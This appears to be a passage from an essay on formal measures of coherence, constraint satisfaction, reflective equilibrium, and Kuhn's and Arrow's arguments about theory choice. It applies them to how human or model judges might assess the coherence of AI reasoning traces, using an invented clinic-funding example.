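BonJour says little about how to combine these conditions. If one trace has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, his list doesn't determine which is more coherent. The third condition also favours long traces, because more sentences allow more connections. The encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, which would remove some of that advantage.

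### Two probabilistic measures

A probabilistic measure expresses how well claims fit together as a single number. The probability that all the claims are true is not an adequate measure, because it can be the same for sets of claims that agree to different degrees. Suppose a crime has one culprit. In one case, two witnesses both name John. In another, one witness names "John or James" and the other "John or Mary". In each case, both statements are true exactly when John did it, so the joint probability is the same, but only the witnesses who both name John fully agree.

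Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, divides the joint probability by the value it would have if the claims were independent:

`Shogenji(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))`

Two independent claims score 1. The score is above 1 if each claim makes the other more probable, below 1 if each makes the other less probable, and 0 if they can't both be true.

Erik Olsson and David Glass each proposed a different measure in 2002. It divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

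`Olsson–Glass(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)`

This score runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 when neither claim can be true without the other.

To compare the measures, imagine 100 clinics. Last year 10 of them flooded and 10 closed for a week, including 5 that did both. In the same group, 60 clinics are short of nurses and 60 have a waiting list, including 50 with both problems. For a clinic picked at random, the scores are:

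| Claims | Each alone | Both | At least one | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It flooded; it closed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| It lacks nurses; it has a waiting list | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 0.71 |

The measures rank the two pairs in opposite orders. Learning that a clinic flooded raises the probability that it closed from 0.1 to 0.5, a fivefold increase. Learning that a clinic lacks nurses raises the probability that it has a waiting list only from 0.6 to 0.83, because a waiting list was likely anyway. But only a third of the clinics that flooded or closed did both, while 71% of those with a nurse shortage or a waiting list had both.

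Olsson suggested that his own measure captures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking the agreement is. Two witnesses who both name John agree no more fully than two who both say "John, Paul or Mary", but the first pair's agreement is more striking because they could more easily have differed.

Philosophers have since proposed many other measures without settling on one. Branden Fitelson's, for example, averages the support that parts of the set give one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koscholke and Jekel tested such measures against people's own assessments of coherence. Two measures, neither of them Fitelson's, matched those assessments more closely than the other established ones did.

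### What these scores would do to a trace

The Olsson–Glass measure wrongly gives high scores to unrelated claims because they are likely to be true. Two independent claims that each have a probability of 0.99 score 0.98, close to the maximum. Two independent claims that each have a probability of 0.6 score 0.43, higher than the score for the flood and the closure. Shogenji's measure correctly gives both pairs 1, its neutral value.

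Shogenji's measure has a different weakness, which is that it rewards repetition. For several claims, it divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If a trace repeats a claim with a probability of 0.5 four times, the four copies score 0.5 / 0.5⁴ = 8. On the Olsson–Glass measure they score 1, the maximum. High scores make sense when four independent witnesses tell the same story, since liars would be unlikely to invent the same one. The claims in a trace all come from one source, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are true. The pairwise similarity and entailment scores used on traces also reward repetition.

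Both measures also give 0 to any set of claims that can't all be true. The clinic trace gets 0 because of its one wrong figure, and a 40-step trace with one such error would also get 0, however good its other steps were. Some philosophers have worked on measures for inconsistent sets, which a checker would need in order to treat coherence as a matter of degree.

It is also unclear where the probabilities would come from. Those in the earlier example came from counting imaginary clinics, but there is nothing to count for "cost per patient should decide". An evaluator could ask how likely the donor would be to accept the principle, but that is a different claim from the principle itself.

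Even with reliable probabilities, a higher score wouldn't mean that a trace is more likely to be true. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin". The three claims are more coherent than the two, but they can't be more probable, since they assert more. Critics replied that the larger set can sometimes be more probable once the comparison takes into account that someone reported each claim. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no informative measure of this kind guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent, each has some credibility, and everything else is equal. Some philosophers dispute the assumptions of these proofs, especially what "everything else" should include.

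### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, define coherence without probabilities. They start with a set of elements, which can be claims, goals or possible actions. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, for example because one explains the other, and a negative constraint if they conflict. Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength.

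The task is to divide the elements into an accepted group and a rejected group. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both, and a negative constraint if it accepts one and rejects the other. The coherence of the division is

`W = sum of the weights of all the constraints it satisfies`

and the best division is the one with the highest *W*. It may leave some constraints unsatisfied, so one conflict doesn't reduce the score to zero. To compare sets of different sizes, Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest dividing *W* by the total weight of all the constraints.

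Their account also covers practical reasoning. An action has a positive constraint with a goal it helps achieve, and two incompatible actions, such as going to Paris and going to London at the same time, have a negative constraint between them.

### The clinic trace with two sets of weights

An evaluator could represent the clinic trace with four elements: "cost per patient should decide", "remoteness matters greatly", "fund A" and "fund B". The cost principle has a positive constraint with "fund A", because A is cheaper. Remoteness has a positive constraint with "fund B". The two recommendations have a negative constraint between them, because the donor can fund only one clinic.

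Suppose the evaluator accepts both principles, because the trace states both, and gives the conflict between the recommendations a weight of 4. The evaluator must still decide which recommendation to accept. The table gives *W* for each option under two sets of invented weights.

| Accepted recommendation | Cost 3, remoteness 2 | Cost 2, remoteness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 3 + 4 = **7** | 2 + 4 = 6 |
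| Fund B | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = **7** |
| Both | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If cost has the larger weight, the most coherent decision is to fund A, and the trace's own recommendation satisfies 6 of a possible 9 units. If remoteness has the larger weight, the most coherent decision is to fund B, which satisfies 7 of 9. Both calculations are correct, but nothing in the trace indicates which column the evaluator should use.

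The result also depends on which claims the evaluator holds fixed. If only the claim about remoteness is fixed, the program can reject both the cost principle and "fund A". Rejecting both counts as satisfying the constraint between them, so funding B satisfies all 9 units under either set of weights. If only the cost principle is fixed, funding A satisfies all 9 units. If neither claim is fixed, both decisions do.

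That tie occurs because swapping the accepted and rejected groups never changes *W*, so a person who reversed all their beliefs would be just as coherent as before. Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid this by favouring some elements, such as the results of observation. Mark Blokpoel and Iris van Rooij formalise two versions of the idea in *Chapter 6* (2025) of an online textbook from Computational Cognitive Science. In one, the program must accept the favoured elements. The other requires someone to choose one more number, the bonus that accepting a favoured element adds to the score. With a bonus, the program can still reject a favoured element that fits badly with everything else.

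A program that discards the cost principle is also no longer assessing the trace as written. The trace asserts the principle and then recommends B, and a reader wants to know how serious that conflict is. Thagard and Verbeurgt's method is better suited to deciding what to believe when not everything on a list can be true. They also concede that it has no good way to score part of a set, so it would be little help in finding the weakest passage in a trace.

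The method would also miss the wrong figure for clinic B, because that conflict involves three figures and Thagard and Verbeurgt's constraints link only two elements at a time. Thagard later reported that larger conflicts can be converted into pairwise ones, but a person or program would first have to notice the conflict.

### Why the best division is hard to find

A person can check every division of four elements by hand, but 100 elements can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many for any computer to try one by one.

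Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that a shortcut for finding the most coherent division is unlikely to exist. When every constraint is negative, the task is the same as MAX CUT, a well-known problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. Finding the most coherent division is therefore at least as hard as MAX CUT. No fast general method is known for MAX CUT or for a solver's check of many statements at once.

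Thagard and Verbeurgt describe an approximation that guarantees a *W* of at least 87.8% of the best possible value. They also used a simple neural network, which has no such guarantee but gave equivalent results apart from ties. Versions of the network have handled cases from law and the history of science with more than 150 claims.

However, Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a division with nearly maximal coherence can differ arbitrarily from the best one. In the clinic example with the larger weight on cost, if the conflict between the recommendations had a weight of 10 instead of 4, funding A would score 13 and funding B 12. Funding B would reach 92% of the maximum even though it is the opposite advice.

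For short traces, the computation is less of an obstacle than the weights. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, notes that programs can find exact solutions to problems of a useful size, and works with arguments of up to about 20 claims.

### Computing a reflective equilibrium

Thagard and Verbeurgt's method keeps or drops claims from a given list, whereas reflective equilibrium involves revising general principles and particular judgements together until the two are consistent. Nelson Goodman described this process in 1955 for rules of logic: people amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls later named the method and used it in ethics.

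Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a model that a computer can run. The user supplies a stock of sentences, the logical relations between them, and the sentences an agent accepts at the start, called the initial commitments. A theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The program scores each combination of a theory and a set of commitments:

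`score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness`

Account measures how well the theory covers the commitments. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones, and has nothing to do with the process behind a model's answer. The three α's are weights that the user chooses.

The program searches for the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then for the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. According to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a summary by one of the model's designers, the process always reaches such a point. The result may still score lower than another combination of theory and commitments that the process never reached.

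Suppose someone starts with the commitments in the clinic trace and considers two theories. The first, "fund the clinic with the lower cost per patient", is simple but requires giving up "fund B". The second adds "unless the other clinic's patients have nowhere else to go", which is more complicated but keeps "fund B". The scores below are invented, whereas the model would calculate them from the logical relations.

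| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lower cost, with the exception | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With weights of 0.4 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, the simple theory scores 0.88 and the theory with the exception scores 0.82, so the person should fund A. Swapping the weights for systematicity and faithfulness puts the theory with the exception ahead by the same margin, and the person should then fund B.

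*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023), a doctoral thesis about this model, examines the features that make a theory good, such as simplicity and broad scope. Freivogel argues that a user has to select these features, define them precisely, weight them and decide how to combine them to suit the purpose of the inquiry. He offers one workable configuration and doesn't claim that it is the only one or the best.

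The choice of formula also affects which combination of theory and commitments scores best. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) reports simulations of several variants of the model. According to its summary, the best-scoring combination was sometimes a single-sentence theory with equally minimal commitments. This was rare overall, but substantially more common in variants with linear formulas than in those with quadratic ones.

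Different starting points can also lead to different results. In simulations for *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel found that the model increased agreement but did not produce a unique outcome. In a different model, from Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), every member of a community was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community had great difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. If people reason this way, two readers could each examine the clinic trace carefully, reach a stable view and still disagree.

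Freivogel's framework is also limited to deductive logic without words such as "all", "some" and "possibly", and it can't represent inductive or probabilistic reasoning. Most of the reasoning in a trace that supports a recommendation is inductive or probabilistic. Someone would also have to translate the trace into formulas first, with the same risks as translating it for a logic solver.

### Who supplies the numbers

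All these methods automate a calculation whose inputs come from somewhere else.

| Method | A program computes | Someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic measures | A score for a set of claims | The formula and the probabilities, separate and joint |
| Constraint satisfaction | The most coherent division, or an approximation | The claims, the constraints, their weights, and which claims to favour |
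| Reflective equilibrium | A theory and revised commitments | The sentences, their logical relations, the initial commitments, and the definitions and weights of the desired features |

Researchers using constraint satisfaction have nearly always built the network of claims by hand. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could do it. They generated 76 networks with between 5 and 23 claims, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", and asked nine models to work out which pairs were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. The best models had F1 scores of about 0.9 out of 1 when few pairs were related, but the highest score was 0.69 when most were. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better. However,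 every pair in the test has an obvious right answer, which is often not true of claims in real arguments.

Huntsman tried a harder case, in which the captain of an American warship had to decide in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was an attacking fighter or an airliner. An earlier study had set the weights by hand. Huntsman had ChatGPT 4 rate the same pairs of claims, looked at the four largest disagreements, and sided with the model in all of them. In two of the four, the earlier study had recognised that the claims were consistent but treated them as inconsistent for technical reasons, so those two are little evidence of who judges better. Another concerned how well the aircraft's failure to answer warnings fits with an intention to attack. The model's rating allowed for technical failures and misunderstandings, which seems sensible, but the rating counts as better only because Huntsman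 judged it so.

The best division depends on the list of claims as much as on the weights. Huntsman also analysed the Melian Dialogue, in which the Greek historian Thucydides has Athens demand the surrender of the island of Melos. With 12 claims, the best division put the Athenian claim that hope is unreliable on the Melian side, and the Melian warning that aggression would make Athens new enemies on the Athenian side. Huntsman read historical significance into both placements. With 20 claims from the same dialogue, the best division put similar versions of both claims on the side that had made them.

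Someone also has to decide which half of a division to accept. In another of Huntsman's examples, language models extracted claims from the televised meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025 and rated how well they fitted together. The best division of six claims about ending the war in Ukraine separated three in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's record of breaking agreements. Accepting either group scores the same. Huntsman broke the tie by treating as an observation the claim that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken agreements. As a result, the method accepted that a ceasefire without guarantees would be meaningless. When no claim has such priority, Huntsman leaves the decision to a user reviewing the output. The clinic trace is such a case, because its two conflicting principles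 cannot be observed.

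## The argument that coherence needs informed judgement

Every formal measure of coherence needs someone to supply weights or probabilities. Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher and historian of science, argued that the standards scientists share do not determine how much weight each should get. Two well-informed people can therefore apply the same standards and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Kuhn was writing about how scientists choose between theories, but his argument is relevant to traces because an evaluator also has to weigh several criteria.

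### Criteria that guide a choice without settling it

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five characteristics of a good theory. It is accurate: its consequences agree with experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, so it explains more than the facts it was designed for. It is simple, and it is fruitful, leading to new findings. Kuhn agrees with the traditional view that these criteria play a vital role in science, but he describes two difficulties in using them.

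One difficulty is that each criterion is imprecise. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in Copernicus's sun-centred system as in Ptolemy's earth-centred one, so in that sense neither was simpler. But to explain the broad features of planetary motion, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Even accuracy can be ambiguous. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights that chemists measured in reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these mattered more.

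The criteria also conflict with one another. Copernicus's system was, in one sense, simpler, but Ptolemy's was more consistent with other theories, because a stationary earth was part of the accepted explanation of how stones fall and water pumps work. Accuracy did not distinguish the two systems until Kepler revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that conflict between criteria is a more basic problem than their vagueness. Scientists can make "simplicity" precise by splitting it into two criteria, ease of calculation and economy of mathematics, but they must then decide how much weight to give each.

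Kuhn's criteria for theories also overlap with criteria for coherence. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, the philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen suggests that a problem a theory can't explain weakens the inferential links within it and so makes it less coherent. On his view, simplicity increases coherence because a simple theory has fewer separate subsystems. BonJour's conditions for coherent beliefs cover much the same features, including many connections and few unexplained anomalies.

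### The argument in steps

Applied to traces, the argument runs as follows:

1. The coherence of a trace depends on several criteria, including consistency, the links between its claims, and the fit between its reasoning and its answer.
2. These criteria are imprecise, so informed people can differ about how they apply to a particular trace.
3. The criteria can conflict, and they include no rule for weighing one against another.
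4. They therefore guide an assessment of coherence without dictating it.
5. Where the criteria leave a verdict open, it deserves trust only if the person who makes it is able to get it right, is in circumstances that allow this, and wants to.
6. Such a verdict is a starting point, and whoever makes it should be ready to revise it for good reasons.
7. Assessing coherence therefore requires informed judgement.

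The first four steps adapt Kuhn. The fifth comes from John Rawls's account of considered judgements, the ones that enter a reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives examples of his three conditions. People making a moral judgement should be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, and not stand to gain or lose from the result.

Rawls would also discard judgements that people make with hesitation, which is more controversial. Critics reply that low confidence is a reason to expect a judgement to be rejected later, not a reason to exclude it from the start. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. Excluding that faint judgement would remove the one most likely to improve their views. Similarly, a reader of traces who vaguely senses that a step is missing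 ought to go back and look for it.

The sixth step comes from Catherine Elgin, who looks for a middle way between "the absolute and the arbitrary" in *Considered Judgment* and takes reflective equilibrium as the standard of rational acceptability. The encyclopedia quotes her view that "initially tenable commitments have a presumption in their favor", though a person may give them up for a reason. She requires these initial commitments because claims can support one another only because someone has ignored the evidence against them. The basketball and chess trace fits together in this way, since it never uses the figure for students who like both.

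Beisbart and Brun (2024) add in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that, for Elgin, the standards for evaluating commitments also need justification. On this view, a reader who applies a rubric to a trace should also be willing to change the rubric.

### Three meanings of "no algorithm"

The fourth step is often put as the claim that no algorithm exists for such choices, which can mean three different things.

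The claim that coherence needs informed judgement can mean that no one has found an algorithm for assessing it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to devise rules for determining which of a set of hypotheses a body of data confirmed best. Most philosophers think he failed, and Kuhn wrote that "no progress" had been made on weighing the criteria. But someone could still succeed. Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, reads Kuhn as going further and treating the search for general and precise criteria as misguided.

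It can also mean that no single algorithm is neutral between reasonable people, which is how Okasha reads Kuhn. Everyone would reject a rule that prefers a theory that does worse on every criterion, but many rules pass this test and weight the criteria differently. Kuhn even writes of "the algorithms of different individuals", but he denies that any one of them is correct for everybody.

Finally, it can mean that no acceptable algorithm exists. This contradicts Kuhn, who thinks there are too many acceptable algorithms, not too few.

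If many weightings are acceptable, an evaluator can choose one, publish it and have a program apply it. A critic who prefers different weights can then rerun the program with those weights. In the clinic trace, the evaluator would publish how many ordinary patients one remote patient counts for. But if no rule is acceptable, publishing the weights doesn't solve the problem.

### Arrow's theorem with three theories

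Okasha gets the strongest claim, that no acceptable algorithm exists, from a theorem about voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine voters' rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Okasha replaces the voters with criteria and the options with theories. The overall ranking may contain ties but not loops, and Arrow's conditions become:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
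- **Pareto:** a theory that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- **Independence:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion is such that whenever it favours one theory over another, the overall ranking does too.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The invented rankings below show how the trouble arises.

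| | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a theory ranks above another if it wins on most criteria. X beats Y on accuracy and scope, Y beats Z on accuracy and simplicity, and Z beats X on simplicity and scope. The result is a loop with no best theory.

Awarding 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third avoids the loop, and all three theories tie on 3 points. But suppose Z falls to last place on simplicity, which moves X up to second. X now has 4 points to Y's 3, although every criterion orders X and Y as before. The overall order of X and Y therefore depends on how Z is ranked, which violates independence.

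No rule can succeed if it treats all theories alike and all criteria alike. Such a rule must give the same verdict whenever two criteria favour one theory and the third favours its rival. If it ranks the theory favoured by two criteria higher, it produces the loop above, and if it ranks the rival higher, it produces the same loop in reverse. The only other option is to declare a tie. Suppose accuracy ranks the theories Z, X, Y, while simplicity and scope both rank them X, Y, Z. The rule then ties X with Z and Z with Y, so it must also tie X with Y. But X beats Y on all three criteria, so the rule violates the Pareto condition.

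Arrow's proof also covers rules that give the criteria unequal weight. The only rules that satisfy the other three conditions make one criterion a dictator.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and Kuhn's examples are mostly pairs, such as Copernicus and Ptolemy. Okasha replies that scientists often compare more than two. For instance, a correlation between x and y might arise because x causes y, because y causes x, or because something else causes both. An evaluator who ranks traces from three models is also comparing more than two options, but one who only labels a single trace is not ranking anything.

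Another response is to accept a dictator. An empiricist might always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain random errors, so the theory with the closest fit may be fitting the errors. For traces, the equivalent would be to make consistency the dictator. The clinic trace would then rank below a trace that says only that the museum closes at five and the train is blue, because the clinic trace contains a faulty division.

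Okasha's preferred response, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, is to give the rule more information than rankings. Bayesian reasoning does this by multiplying a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.5 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.2, while its rival has a prior of 0.2 and gives the evidence 0.6. The rival wins, by 0.12 to 0.10. If the rival gave the evidence only 0.4, it would lose, by 0.08 to 0.10. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that used only rankings would have to choose the same theory both times.

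This requires measurements that can be compared across criteria. In a reply to Okasha, Jacob Stegenga argues that such measurements are rarely available. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees that some cases of theory choice lack them, but points out that the criteria don't all need to share one scale. If accuracy and simplicity each have a scale with a true zero, a scientist can compare a percentage gain in one with a percentage loss in the other, which is enough to avoid Arrow's theorem.

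Michael Morreau rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. According to Okasha, he argues that if one theory is simpler than another, this could not have been otherwise, so a rule need not handle cases where the order is reversed. Accuracy is different, because other data could have favoured the other theory. Okasha accepts this criticism but points out that versions of Arrow's result hold even when some combinations of rankings are excluded.

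Okasha reports John Weymark's partial answer that an acceptable rule exists when there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties. However, among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* adds that James Nguyen later pointed to a proof that Morreau's restriction allows acceptable rules.

Morreau's reply is less helpful for traces, because a developer has to write a checker before knowing which traces it will receive, and so can't rule out awkward combinations. This is true even though the text of each trace is fixed and so, in Morreau's sense, the trace could hardly have been more or less consistent than it is. If the checker works only from rankings, the theorem remains a problem.

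Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen give two other replies. In *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017), they argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously what Kuhn wrote about subjective elements. Scientists have to decide what an ambiguous criterion such as simplicity means in a given case, and Okasha's framework leaves that decision out. In *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017), they argue that the threat also depends on treating rationality as all or nothing.

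A count supports the second reply. Three criteria can rank three theories in 216 ways if there are no ties, and ranking the theories by a majority of the criteria produces a loop in only 12 of them, or about 6%. A rule that works in the other 94% may be good enough, especially if it flags the loops. Real criteria don't produce every combination equally often, though, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

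### Grades instead of rankings

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion, from Excellent down to Poor, instead of ranking the theories. The grades have an order but no numerical values, so it makes no sense to average them. He shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy conditions much like Arrow's.

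To choose among these rules, Boyer-Kassem adds a condition to limit the effect of mistakes and exaggeration. A criterion that favours the losing theory should not be able to raise that theory's overall grade, or lower the winner's. No rule meets this condition in every case, but if it has to hold only for pairs of theories on which the criteria conflict, Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets it.

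Majority Judgment gives each theory its median grade, the one in the middle when the grades are in order. Boyer-Kassem imagines how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two systems:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good | Good |

The rule breaks the tie by comparing the remaining grades. Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Neither pair is better throughout, so Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together. If the astronomer gives simplicity double weight, Copernicus wins.

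The proposal therefore counters the claim that no acceptable rule exists, but supports Kuhn's claim that no single rule is neutral. Boyer-Kassem acknowledges this and presents his framework as a formal account of Kuhn's thesis. The astronomer still has to supply the grades and weights, and decide that "Good" means the same for accuracy as for simplicity.

Combining several people's views requires another choice. In the following example from Boyer-Kassem, three scientists grade two theories as Good (G) or Fair (F). Each cell gives the grade for the first theory, then the grade for the second.

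| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | G / G | G / G | F / F | G / G |
| Second criterion | G / G | F / F | F / G | F / G |
| Third criterion | F / F | G / F | F / F | F / F |
| Median for the scientist | G / G | G / F | F / F | |

The first theory is Good and the second Fair if we take the median of the scientists' medians, in the bottom row. The grades are reversed if we take the median of the criteria's medians, in the last column. Boyer-Kassem generally favours combining each scientist's grades first, because it lets scientists use different criteria. A funding agency that defines its criteria in advance might prefer to combine the grades for each criterion first, because that shows more clearly why the group reached its view. A team of people grading traces would face the same choice.

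Majority Judgment can also hide a serious fault in a trace. Suppose a trace is graded Excellent for consistency, Excellent for the links between its claims, and Poor for the fit between reasoning and answer, because the answer reverses the conclusion. Its median grade is Excellent, even though it has the fault a safety evaluator most needs to find. The evaluator could require every trace to pass a separate test of fit before grading the other criteria, but choosing which criterion to test separately also requires judgement.

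Grading does not remove the difficulty with the clinic trace either. Suppose a reader grades the trace Poor for consistency, because of the wrong figure, and Good for its links. If the reader takes "cost per patient should decide" as a strict rule, the answer contradicts the reasoning, so the fit and the median are both Poor. If the reader takes it as a default, the fit could be Good, which would make the median Good too.

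### Does "judgement" excuse mistakes?

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that Kuhn's argument makes it too easy to avoid the facts. In seminar notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, he points out that Kuhn first calls his criteria "characteristics" of a good theory and relabels them "values" about ten pages later. Norton's chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* explains that calling the criteria values implies that scientists are free to choose them. When two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but they can hold conflicting values without either being wrong.

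Norton argues that some of the criteria have a factual basis that Kuhn leaves out. An inconsistent theory can't be true, because contradictory claims about the world can't both be true. People have long taken a theory's entailing true observations as a sign that the theory is true. Norton finds simplicity harder to defend, since the world isn't simple.

He tests Kuhn's account by applying it to a cult with an elaborate doctrine. Its members could have stable values that are vague and sometimes conflict, and could have long, reasoned arguments about them. They would meet Kuhn's standard for rational debate even though their doctrines were fantasies. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, similarly finds that Kuhn's values lack an epistemological basis. He argues that methods should be reliable means of reaching the truth, but accepts that deciding which methods are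 relevant and how much each counts still takes judgement.

The cult comparison is a reason not to rely on agreement alone when assessing traces. Evaluators could learn the same rubric, apply it in the same way and defend their verdicts to one another while all mistaking fluent writing for good reasoning. A reader who answers every criticism with "that is my judgement" has the same problem.

Kuhn's argument doesn't support such a reader, because it leaves room for disagreement only where the criteria don't settle the verdict. The division in the clinic trace is wrong regardless of anyone's values, so a reader who accepted "fund B" only because of the wrong figure has to withdraw that verdict once someone points out the mistake. Two readers who weigh remoteness differently may still disagree after the correction, without either having made an error that the trace can show.

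*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists who weight the criteria differently will still converge when one theory beats its rivals on every criterion. Its examples include Newton's physics compared with that of Descartes's followers, and Darwin's theory compared with creationism. Readers should likewise agree about a trace that does well, or badly, on every criterion. Kuhn's argument matters most for mixed cases like the clinic trace.

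### What makes a judgement informed

Rawls's three conditions apply fairly easily to reading a trace. A reader can judge it if they understand the subject and the task. The circumstances are right if the reader has the full trace, not a summary, and enough time to read it. The reader's motives are sound if they don't gain from passing or failing the model.

These conditions make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still be confident in a gross mistake. So the judgement also has to be open to correction. A reader who calls the clinic trace a reversal should be able to point to the sentence about cost and to the recommendation, and explain how they conflict. Another reader can then reply that the sentence only states a default. No one can check the verdict if the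 first reader can't say what would change their mind.

Evidence that someone judges well should also come from outside their own verdicts. If a reader's verdicts look right to that reader, this gives an evaluator no evidence that the reader is reliable. Norman Daniels similarly proposed that, in reflective equilibrium, a background theory must not rest on the judgements it helps to support.

Beisbart and Brun argue that a general theory of justification can't determine in advance when to trust intuition, perception or memory. People have to find out how reliable each source is, partly by empirical research, and use the results when deciding which judgements to keep. An evaluator can treat a model judge as another such source.

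### Whether a trained model can exercise judgement

A model judge is an algorithm in the sense that a computer runs it as a series of arithmetical steps. Kuhn's argument concerns a narrower kind of algorithm, a shared rule that leads everyone who applies it to the same verdict. No one programs a model judge with a rule for weighing a contradiction against a missing link, and any weighting it uses comes from training. Its prompt may contain explicit rules, such as Santano's ordered list of faults, but the model must still decide whether an idea in a trace is tentative or settled.

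Since Kuhn accepts that each scientist may have their own algorithm, he can't object to an automated judge merely because it follows one. His argument does count against treating any one model's or person's weighting of the criteria as the neutral standard.

Kuhn's account of how scientists learn is also compatible with using trained models to judge coherence. Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* describes his view that solved problems, used as examples, "can replace explicit rules". Students learn to recognise that a new problem is similar to ones they have seen, often without being able to state the rule. A trained model resembles such a student more than a logic solver does. But learning from examples doesn't guarantee learning the right lesson, and a model trained on persuasive prose may have learned to reward persuasiveness. Kuhn trusts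 the collective judgement of scientists with a particular training, not everyone who learns from examples.

Some philosophers set a higher standard. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 2019 that present computers calculate impressively but lack judgement, which he thinks requires a commitment to the world and responsibility for getting it right. If he is correct, a model's verdict is more like an instrument reading, and the judgement belongs to the person who decides how far to rely on it. That person would still need to know how accurate the instrument is, and on which kinds of trace. The practical requirements are therefore much the same on either view:

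| Requirement | Human reader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Able to judge | Understands the subject and the task | Has judged similar traces correctly |
| Suitable circumstances | Has the full trace and enough time | Has the full trace, and irrelevant text doesn't sway it |
| No stake in the verdict | Doesn't gain from either result | Its training didn't reward one verdict regardless of the trace |
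| Open to correction | Changes the verdict for a good reason | Changes the verdict for a good reason, and not otherwise |

Existing judges have trouble with some of these. Tu and colleagues found that irrelevant statements swayed GPT-4o. When Cox and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini a second time, it reversed some of its verdicts. These reversals were not corrections, since no one had given the model a reason to change. Other models may do better.

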